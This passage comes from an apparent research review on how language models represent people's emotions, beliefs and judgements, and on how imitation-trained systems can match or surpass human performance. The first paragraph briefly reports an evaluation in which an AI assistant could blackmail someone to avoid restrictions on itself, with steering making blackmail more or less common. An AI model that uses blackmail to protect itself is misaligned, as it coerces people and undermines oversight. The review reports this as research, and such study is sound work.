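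The emotion vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail somebody to avoid restrictions on itself, adding "desperate" made blackmail more common and adding "calm" made it rarer. So representations that the model probably learned by predicting text about people also affect how it behaves as an assistant. These experiments provide less evidence about whether the model uses the vectors to predict what people will do.

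A model of a particular person would also have to keep track of who feels what. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The model used the same two representations for users, assistants and invented characters. If a text says that one friend is calm and another is anxious, and later refers to one of them as "her", the vector for that friend's emotion becomes active again.

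They looked for a lasting record of each character's emotional state and did not find one. A probe trained to find it did well on invented dialogues, even when the character hid the emotion, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content. The model may instead look up a character's emotion when it needs it, much as Llama appears to look up Carla's belief about the cup. If so, the model represents the emotion separately from the person who has it and can reuse each representation, as in a structured psychological model.

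Models represent whole characters more simply. Anthropic describes research that mapped personas in several open-weights models. One direction in this map separates the helpful assistant and other professional types from the remaining characters. Editing models to move them away from the assistant along this direction made them more likely to present themselves as someone else. A character's position along this direction is again a latent variable, since it measures how assistant-like the character is without specifying any beliefs or aims.

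Any of these findings may hold for only part of a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions for concepts such as factuality can shift during a conversation, even when the model is only given a script that another model wrote. The same edit along one of these directions can then have a very different effect later in the conversation.

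### The people behind the ratings

Research on reward model biases has focused on the answers rather than the people who rated them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines whether reward models favour long or polite answers regardless of quality. *SteerRM* (2026) compares a reward model's internal activity on pairs of answers that differ in format or style, identifies the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new answers. A preference is a surface regularity if an engineer can treat it as one feature of the text and switch it off. Neither paper tests whether a reward model also represents what raters believe or overlook.

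More is known about what a system can gain from information about a rater. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained language models to predict individual people's ratings with and without such information. They measured its value by how much it reduced the average log loss $L$ on raters whom the model had not met in training:

$$I = L_{\text{item only}} - L_{\text{item and rater information}}.$$

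This comparison is like the earlier one between predictors that did and did not use a judge's length bias. Examples of a rater's past ratings improved predictions most. A "value profile", a short description of the rater's values that another language model inferred from those examples, was second. On the four large datasets, the best profiles kept over 70 per cent of the usable information in the examples. Demographic facts such as age and education added little, though party affiliation helped predict political opinions.

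Sorting people into a few broad groups captured much of the variation in their judgements. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters into two groups, they kept 60 per cent of the usable information about ratings of chatbot safety and 51 per cent for political opinions. Eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, perhaps because people disagree about these in more varied ways.

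For safety ratings and political opinions, a latent variable with eight possible values is nearly as useful as a personal description. That counts against the idea that low loss on such data requires a detailed model of each judge's psychology. But the predictor still has to know what a person who holds particular values would say about a new item. Its predictions changed in sensible ways when the description changed, so it seems to have some reusable knowledge of how values lead to judgements, most likely from its earlier training on text. Neither this comparison nor mutual information can detect errors that all raters share.

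### Simulating groups of people

Internal studies usually test one kind of representation at a time. For a broader test of what models can predict about people, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. A model has to predict what share of a group gave each answer. If $P$ is the group's actual distribution of answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split across the options, the score is

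$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where the total variation distance, TVD, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. (In practice they average the denominator over each dataset.) Suppose 70 per cent of judges call a summary "good". A prediction of 60 per cent scores 50, because it is half as far from the truth as an even split. A prediction of 95 per cent scores −25, although it correctly identifies the majority view.

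The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than simply predicting an even split. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The best model dates from early 2025, so today's models may well do better.

Scores vary widely across the tasks in this average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.0 on people's ratings of chatbot safety and 67.2 on a survey of American opinion, but only 5.5 on choices between gambles and −19.2 on jokes. Marking summaries is probably more like rating chatbot answers than rating jokes, though all three are fuzzy judgements.

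Models were best at predicting people's stated opinions and worse at predicting their choices. Familiarity with how various groups tend to answer surveys could explain much of this success, and it doesn't require a model of how anyone reaches an opinion. Two other results fit this explanation. Across the eight models that Hu and colleagues compared on other benchmarks, scores for predicting people's responses correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The models also did worse when asked about a specific group instead of the general population, especially a group defined by how religious its members were, although the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which groups differ.

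Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a base model follow requests, made models better at reproducing people's answers to some questions and worse at others. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to base models matching the whole distribution of answers and tuned models seeking a high reward. In their analysis, tuning raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the range of answers.

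Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to model human behaviour more directly. They made Centaur by training Llama models further on Psych-101, a large collection of data from psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to test how well Centaur generalises, because it contains many tasks unlike those experiments. Centaur improved on the base model and kept the base model's ability to predict divided opinion, but it scored only 8.54, compared with 16.56 for a version of Llama with ordinary instruction tuning.

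This result gives some reason to doubt that a model fitted to enough laboratory choices will predict people in general. If Centaur had learned separate, reusable representations of people's beliefs and aims, they should have helped it more with unfamiliar questions. It may instead have learned regularities specific to particular kinds of experiment. The comparison isn't conclusive, because part of the other model's lead probably comes from following the test's instructions better, not from knowing more about people.

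### Choices that people get wrong

The low score on gambles agrees with an earlier finding. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A perfectly rational player would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48, but GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.94 when the model was prompted to reason step by step.

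Reasoning made the predictions more rational but not much more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the predictions' correlation with expected value from 0.41 to 0.93, but their correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers came closer to people's choices. Hu and colleagues also found that extra reasoning did not meaningfully improve results on their benchmark. They suspect that such reasoning is too rational to predict people who rely on rules of thumb.

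A model can compute an expected value without representing anyone's mind, so these predictions alone don't require a model of human minds. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. People and models saw which of several sets of objects someone had chosen, and inferred how much that person liked each object. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the human participants'. As in the fishing game, inferring a preference from a choice requires considering what else the person could have taken. Of the behavioural results, this one best fits a structured psychological model, though that model links choices to aims without including people's typical errors, which is an important omission.

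People also interpret one another's choices as more rational than those choices really are, which is why the inferences of people and models agree so closely. A language model may therefore have learned how people explain behaviour better than how they behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text contributes to this, because writers and editors remove many mistakes from books and articles before publication.

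The mistakes are regular enough to learn. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues showed that fairly simple machine-learning models could predict these choices after training on them. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that human errors are predictable, but it also suggests that a system needs records of the errors to learn them. Ratings provide such records whenever the judges are mistaken. A model trained only on text may represent what people believe and want well but still underestimate how often they make mistakes.

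Sun and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce a pupil's incorrect reasoning on a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 and the much weaker GPT-5-nano scored 0.58. When the task was to imitate a particular person, GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 and GPT-5-nano scored 0.23.

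## Why imitation is expected to stop at the human level

If training by imitation succeeds completely, the system does what people do, so it seems that it will do no better than they do. Whether that follows depends partly on which people the system is compared with, since it can be better than most doctors and still worse than the best one.

### Four grades of better than human

Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) distinguishes four grades of superhuman performance. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to question $q$, $\bar{a}(q)$ the computer's answer and $\hat{a}_i(q)$ the answer of person $i$ of $n$ people. The computer's error is $E[(a-\bar{a})^2]$, the squared distance from the correct answer, averaged over questions. Each grade sets a different human benchmark that this error must not exceed.

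Suppose two doctors predict how many weeks two patients will take to recover, and both patients take 10 weeks. The first doctor predicts 11 and 16, and the second predicts 6 and 12. The last column of the table gives the error that a computer would have to match.

| Grade | Human benchmark | Formula | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ | 14.3 |
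| Medium | The averaged answer | $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2\big]$ | 9.1 |
| Strong | The best person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ | 10.0 |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | $E\big[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2\big]$ | 2.5 |

The averaged answer beats the better doctor here because the two doctors' errors on the first patient partly cancel. If the second doctor had said 14 and 12, both would have erred in the same direction, and the average's error would have been 11.1, worse than the better doctor's 10. So the medium and strong grades have no fixed order, as Cunningham notes.

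Cunningham thinks imitation can easily reach the first three grades, by reducing noise and combining different people's expertise. He leaves open whether it can reach the super-strong grade, where the computer has to match whichever doctor is closer each time.

### Judgements that track a fact and judgements that make it so

All four formulas require a correct answer. For the question "Will this treatment work?", the patient's recovery determines the answer, and every doctor in the hospital may be wrong about it. But readers' own judgement determines the answer to "Is this sentence clear to readers?" Cunningham puts reading comprehension in this second group, since a sentence means roughly what the average person takes it to mean. Content moderation is similar when the correct label is defined as a majority vote or the considered view of a senior employee.

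When the majority's answer counts as correct, the majority is always right, so somebody answers each question correctly. A computer can then equal the majority vote, or the best person on each question, but it cannot beat either. It can still beat every individual, because few people side with the majority every time. Cunningham thinks computers appear to outdo people on such tests either because they are more consistent or because the test compares them with amateurs on questions whose answers experts have set. He allows for rare exceptions, such as a sentence made up entirely of the word "buffalo", which has a meaning under the rules of English that hardly anyone would find without help.

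Many fuzzy tasks involve both kinds of judgement. Whether a summary correctly reports who sued whom depends on the facts of the case, while how easy it is to follow depends on its readers. Labels can also hide the difference. Whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on what people think, but most image-recognition tests treat human labels as correct, so a computer that spotted a dog everyone else had missed would be marked wrong. To avoid this, Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of dogs for the test, or blurring existing photographs to make them harder to recognise.

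### Slow judgements

A system can also improve on people's quick judgements by predicting what they would conclude after more thought. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a project on judgements that "require time and resources", such as deciding whether a politician's claim is true. A student might like a recorded lecture after 30 seconds and reject it after five hours of checking its facts. A system that predicted the later verdict would be more useful than the student's first impression and would still apply the student's own standards.

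Slow judgements are expensive to collect, so Ought and researchers at Oxford tried to predict them from a few slow judgements and many fast ones. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), more than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements. Some questions required rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it for another four minutes. Other questions were about political statements, which participants could research online for up to eight minutes.

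On the estimation questions, always predicting 50 per cent gave a mean squared error of 0.138 against the slow judgements. The best method reduced this to 0.098 with all the slow judgements in the training data, and to 0.112 when the researchers hid about 97 per cent of them. Fast judgements therefore made up for much of the missing data.

Evans and colleagues also found that knowing the true answers helped to predict people's judgements only after adjusting for how people respond to the truth. A predictor that gave the true answers with complete confidence had an error of 0.216, much worse than always saying 50 per cent, because people often remained unsure or wrong even after thinking. Its error fell to 0.111 when it instead gave every true statement the average probability that people assigned to true statements, and every false statement the average for false ones.

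The experiment is a weak test of the idea, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Slow judgements differed less from fast ones than the researchers had hoped, and differences between participants were hard to separate from noise. One of the two best methods used neither the text of the question nor the identity of the person answering. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not have worked on a question that nobody had answered. The questions in both tasks also had true answers. The researchers tried a third task whose questions did not, in which scientists judged how useful a paper was for their own research, but they collected too little data.

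### What a perfect imitator would do

The simplest reason to expect a ceiling is that a system can reach the lowest possible log loss only by reproducing people's answers, mistakes included. The ceiling depends on how the system turns its predictions into answers. Suppose again that 70 per cent of readers approve of the summary that reverses who sued whom. A system that picks its answer at random according to its predicted probabilities will be right 30 per cent of the time, like the average reader. A system that always gives the most probable answer will always be wrong about this summary, but always right about one that 70 per cent of readers judge correctly.

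A perfect imitator therefore does as well as the average person if it answers in the first way, and as well as the majority if it answers in the second. The majority can do much better than most individuals, but neither way of answering removes an error that most people share.

An imitator may also do worse than the person it imitates. Cunningham uses a simple model in which each question has several features, scored 1 or −1, and the answer is a weighted sum of them. Suppose there are two features with true weights of 3 and 1, so question (1, 1) has the answer 4 and question (1, −1) has the answer 2. A person who has seen both answers can work out both weights. If she writes down both answers, a computer that starts from the same assumptions will learn the same weights and answer every question as she does. If she writes down only the first, the computer will give each feature a weight of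 2 and predict 0 for the second question, while she would correctly answer 2.

Cunningham's model implies that, on questions outside the record, such a computer will on average do worse than the person it learned from. This result assumes the computer learned from one person, but most training data come from many people.

### Small mistakes that lead to larger ones

When a system answers separate questions, a mistake on one does not affect the next. But in driving or writing, each action changes the situation the system faces next. A program that copies a careful driver may drift towards the edge of the road. Because the driver never went there, the program has no example of how to steer back and is likely to make further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors can compound.

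Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task and $\epsilon$ the imitator's error rate in situations that the expert visits. If each step can cost at most 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of following a policy, then the imitator $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

An imitator with error rate $\epsilon$ makes about $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average over a task of $T$ steps, and each mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, an average of up to 10 steps may be spoiled, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

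This is an upper limit, but on some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a system trained on correct sequences has to continue from its own outputs. With the same error rate and length, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average.

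Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert records the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. If it then makes mistakes at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is at most two steps' worth of cost, the limit in the example is 0.2 instead of 10. DAgger is still imitation learning, so compounding errors come from gaps in what the demonstrations cover, not from imitation itself.

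Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that a fixed set of demonstrations is enough under some conditions. The system must train with log loss, be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and use the same parameters at every step. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. The limit on how far the system's performance can fall short of the expert's then grows in proportion to the length of the task, so doubling the length doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it. If the total reward available does not depend on the task's length, neither does the limit. Earlier analyses added up errors step by step, whereas Foster and colleagues compared whole sequences of actions.

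The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. For imitators trained to copy a simulated walking robot and a program that plays an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as the task got longer, when total reward was held fixed. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

The conditions matter for systems that imitate people because human writers do not always continue a sentence in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert acts partly at random, the imitator's shortfall can again grow with the square of the length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Compounding errors can explain why an imitator falls short of its teacher, but not why an imitator that avoids them should stop at the teacher's level.

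### Copying the form without the substance

A machine may also be unable to do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system is appealing because it should never do anything its user wouldn't do. His counterexample is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

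By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time. This maximises the chance that it does the same thing as the person and makes the two hardest to tell apart. Log loss favours the same policy, because the person never stacks slowly and any probability the robot gives to slow stacking is wasted. The owner wants slow, successful stacking, which never appears in the demonstrations. Christiano suggests having the robot maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. That would replace copying demonstrations with training on ratings.

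Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained small language models, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, to reproduce tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers on a wide range of topics. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On a set of factual questions, however, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after the imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. More imitation data did little to improve scores on tests of knowledge, coding or mathematics, and sometimes lowered them.

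The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same in 13 per cent of cases before imitation training and 81 per cent after the most training. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list in 83 per cent of cases. The share of the model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitator gave a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think crowd workers missed such errors because they lacked specialist knowledge or much time. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers' ratings.

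The teacher in this study was an AI system, but a model that imitates human experts could fail in the same way. If it lacks the knowledge behind an expert's answer, it can still reduce its loss by copying the expert's tone and layout. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that training a model on answers it lacks the knowledge to produce may teach it to guess.

The study's other results show that the limit was not fixed. Training the model on about 6,000 examples similar to the factual questions raised its score to 27 per cent, most of the way to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. The imitators were small models from 2023, and their imitation data was roughly a thousandth of what a base model learns from. The study therefore supports a ceiling that is set by the imitator's own abilities and rises as base models improve.

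### A snapshot of a person

Even a perfect copy of a person may fall behind, because the person goes on learning. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation can capture what someone knows and does at a given time, but not how they learn over months and years. The missing ability is continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines as "the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence". Most current AI systems do not have it built in. By default, a chatbot has no record of what a user explained in an earlier conversation.

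Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the argument with a deep Q-network, a program that learns video games by trial and reward. It starts by playing Breakout at random and improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose engineers train a transformer to predict the Q-network's moves throughout this history, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer might copy the Q-network well at any stage it has seen. But to keep improving as the Q-network does, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of adjustments to the Q-network's weights using only its own temporary internal activity.

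Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer can only come as close to this as its frozen computation allows. Engineers could carry out the millions of adjustments themselves, but they would then be running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

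Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an imaginary person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least in a way that would extend to years of building a field absent from the training data.

One commenter objected that a language model can write notes to itself. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before it produces a token, but it can then read that token back and continue from there. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data without any linear algebra and then given textbooks on the subject. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to make sense of the whole text again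 for each token with the same frozen weights. It would be no more able to understand its own notes than the textbooks, whereas a human student's brain would change over weeks of study.

The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it could use later. Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about how much a model can learn from text it has only read.

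Another commenter thought the limit came from transformers, not from imitation. A recurrent network updates an internal state at every step and could in principle store what it learns there. A third commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The demonstrations lasted 50 steps and the imitator kept learning successfully until step 100, so this is a real, if tiny, case of imitating a learner beyond the demonstrations. But the method it copied needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could train or run a recurrent network that imitates learning on a useful scale.

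Some published work appears to go further. Laskin and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on the learning histories of other AI systems, a method called algorithm distillation. Byrnes objects that papers in this field rarely distinguish learning a task from learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video-game opponent's weak point may then win in five minutes, but has learned only where the weak point is. He proposes ending the demonstrations while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator goes on to play better than anything it has seen. A commenter cited a graph from one paper as evidence that an imitator had done this, but later conceded that he had misread it.

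It is hard to tell which tasks Byrnes's claim covers. Another critic pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to rule out imitating a programmer through an eight-hour task that involves getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do such work by recombining what it already knows. But this answer could explain any success unless someone specifies in advance which tasks require new concepts.

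Byrnes does not rule out superintelligent language models. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, and may find ways to turn a model's experience into lasting changes to its weights, but Byrnes would credit any resulting superintelligence to those methods and not to imitation. His argument also limits an imitator's later development more than its initial ability. A system that combined the knowledge of many doctors might outperform each of them today, and would lose that advantage only as the doctors learned things it had not.

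## How an imitator can surpass the people it learned from

Combining many people's knowledge is one of five ways that Cunningham says a system trained to imitate people can outperform them. The table gives an example of each way and the highest of his four grades that he expects it to reach. That grade is either strong (as good as the best person overall) or super-strong (as good as the best person on each question).

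| Mechanism | Example | Highest grade | What the system has to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Giving one consistent verdict where readers' verdicts vary | Strong | People's most common answer |
| Combining specialists | Answering like a hydrologist about water and like an entomologist about insects | Strong | Which answers go with which topics |
| Interpolating between people | Translating between two languages that no one person speaks | Super-strong | The subject people write about |
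| Better prior assumptions | Finding a cycle in astronomers' records that they missed | Super-strong | The subject people write about |
| Using tacit knowledge | Writing something more persuasive than its readers could write | Super-strong | How people react to a piece of work |

None of the five ways requires a structured psychological model. Removing noise and using tacit knowledge both depend on predicting people's responses, but an imitator may be able to do that from surface regularities alone.

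### Removing noise

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and judges choose the right one 70 per cent of the time on every item. A perfect imitator that samples its answers in the same proportions is also right 70 per cent of the time. If it always gives the most likely answer instead, it is right every time. In this ideal case, removing noise reaches the super-strong grade, because nobody can beat a system that makes no errors.

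Now suppose judges are right 80 per cent of the time on three quarters of the items and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average is the same:

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

But the most likely label is now wrong on a quarter of the items, so a system that always gives that label is right 75 per cent of the time. Shared errors have reduced its gain over the average judge from 30 percentage points to 5.

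Adding judges helps only up to a point. A majority vote of nine independent judges would be right 90 per cent of the time if all items were equally hard, but 80 per cent if judges usually got the hardest quarter wrong. With more judges, accuracy would rise towards 100 per cent in the first case and eventually fall towards 75 per cent in the second, because a large group is much less likely than a small one to get a hard item right by luck.

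Psychologists were studying imitators that outperform their teachers long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked when a mathematical model of a clinician's judgements would be more accurate than the clinician. In this method, called judgmental bootstrapping, researchers fit a simple formula to an expert's predictions and use the formula instead of the expert. According to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, such formulas predict outcomes better than human judges.

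*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) attributes the improvement to reliability. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, while an expert's judgement may vary from day to day. Dawes suggested another explanation, that almost any linear formula may beat human judges if its weights have the right signs. If so, the formula's success may depend little on the details of what it learned from the expert.

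Information about individual judges can help remove noise. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Several doctors labelled each case, but each doctor saw only a small share of the cases. Training on majority votes or label proportions ignores who gave which label. Guan and colleagues instead modelled each doctor separately and learned how much weight to give each one, which improved the diagnoses. A doctor's weight is a latent variable, like a judge's strictness.

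### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess is a good test of noise removal because the results of games show who plays better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers to continue the written records of human games from the website Lichess. They made three training sets from about a billion games, leaving out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received the moves and results but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

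Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. If $p(y)$ is the predicted probability of move $y$, the usual rule is to play it with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with its predicted probability. If it gives two possible moves probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, it plays the more likely one 84 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.98 per cent at 0.1.

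The researchers tested temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These two models surpassed the best players they learned from only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best of those players at any temperature.

A short proof shows why the temperature matters. Suppose $k$ players $f_1, \dots, f_k$ contribute equally to the data and face the same positions. The perfect imitator $\bar{f}$ learns the average of their move probabilities, so its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

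$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that samples from its predictions unchanged performs at the average of the players it learned from, so it cannot beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable move.

An imitator can surpass the players it learned from when they have different strengths. Suppose there are ten possible moves in each position, and two players each always find the best move in half of all positions and play at random in the other half, with each player strong where the other is weak. Each finds the best move 55 per cent of the time. In every position, averaging the two players' move probabilities gives the best move a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, so an imitator that learns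 this average and picks the most probable move always plays the best one.

The improvement in the chess models came mainly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the researchers compared moves sampled at temperatures of 0.001 and 1 in the same positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

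Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because its training data were less diverse. Among positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the set capped at 1000 and least in the set capped at 1500. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three training sets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur.

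A rating of 1500 is also far below that of the best human players, so the models surpassed the people in their training data but not people in general. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert.

### Combining what different people know

Removing noise treats everyone's answer alike, but some people know more about a question than others. Cunningham imagines a system that learns to recognise tumours from scans labelled by several radiologists. A paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals'. Because the right specialist labels each kind of scan, the system could outperform both of them overall without being told who the experts are.

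The same thing happens with text as long as people mostly write about what they know. Cunningham expects it to fail on topics where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories. He also conjectures that if specialists wrote about everything, a system would learn the average of their views and do worse in each field than that field's specialist.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mechanism skill selection and state a condition for it. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be how well two authors answer question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ and $g(b \mid x)$ be their shares of the answers to it in the training data. A system that samples from its predictions can beat both authors only if

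$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

which means that the authors must tend to write more where they are better.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 20 per cent of the time in the other's, so each averages 55 per cent. A system that samples from its predictions is right 76 per cent of the time if each expert writes 80 per cent of the answers in their own field, 55 per cent if each writes half, and 34 per cent if each writes only 20 per cent. Skill selection can therefore beat the best author even at a temperature of 1. The chess proof does not rule this out because it assumes that all players face the same positions.

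Abreu and colleagues tested three mechanisms on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. In the test of noise removal, which they call skill denoising, each expert had only some of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. When 100 experts each had 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. It could do this because the experts' errors were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer was often the most common one even though most experts did not give it. At a temperature of 1, models remained about as accurate as a single expert.

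Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so it is generous to assume that their errors are independent. Skill selection can overcome a shared misconception if the people who know better write enough of the text. In the paper's test of skill selection, a model could become almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts. But the simulated experts were very disciplined. When they came to a fact in a field they knew nothing about, they wrote it down at most a fifth as often as a fact in a field they knew perfectly. Their false beliefs also seem to have been generated separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much specialisation is needed to outweigh a misconception that all the non-experts share.

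Interpolation can answer questions that no specialist could. Suppose one doctor has seen an elderly smoker recover in eight weeks and a young smoker in four. Another has seen an elderly smoker recover in eight weeks and an elderly non-smoker in six. Neither can tell how long a young non-smoker will take, because the first has no evidence about the effect of smoking and the second has none about the effect of age. A system that learns from both doctors' records, and assumes that the two effects are additive, starts from the elderly smoker's eight weeks and subtracts four for youth and two for not smoking. It predicts two weeks, which is correct if the effects are in fact additive.

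The skill generalisation test by Abreu and colleagues required a similar step. One expert might know where a singer was born and another who is mayor of that town, and the model must name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. To do this, it has to represent both experts' knowledge in common terms. It also needs enough examples of combined facts that learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising every answer.

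Combining different experts' knowledge proved much harder than skill selection. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts knew. It recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 per cent of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, while a simple shortcut scored 20 per cent. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60 per cent, but each step then required only a fact that some expert knew.

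Abreu and colleagues' framework explains how a system can combine abilities that people already have. They acknowledge that it does not cover "skill discovery", in which a system acquires an ability that nobody in its training data had.

A learner's priors, or what it expects before it sees any data, affect which patterns it finds, so better priors might make some discoveries possible. If astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, a system whose priors favour cycles might learn it by predicting the records. Cunningham notes that the wording of the prompt would then matter. The system might give an astronomer's answer when asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but might use the cycle to give a better one when asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

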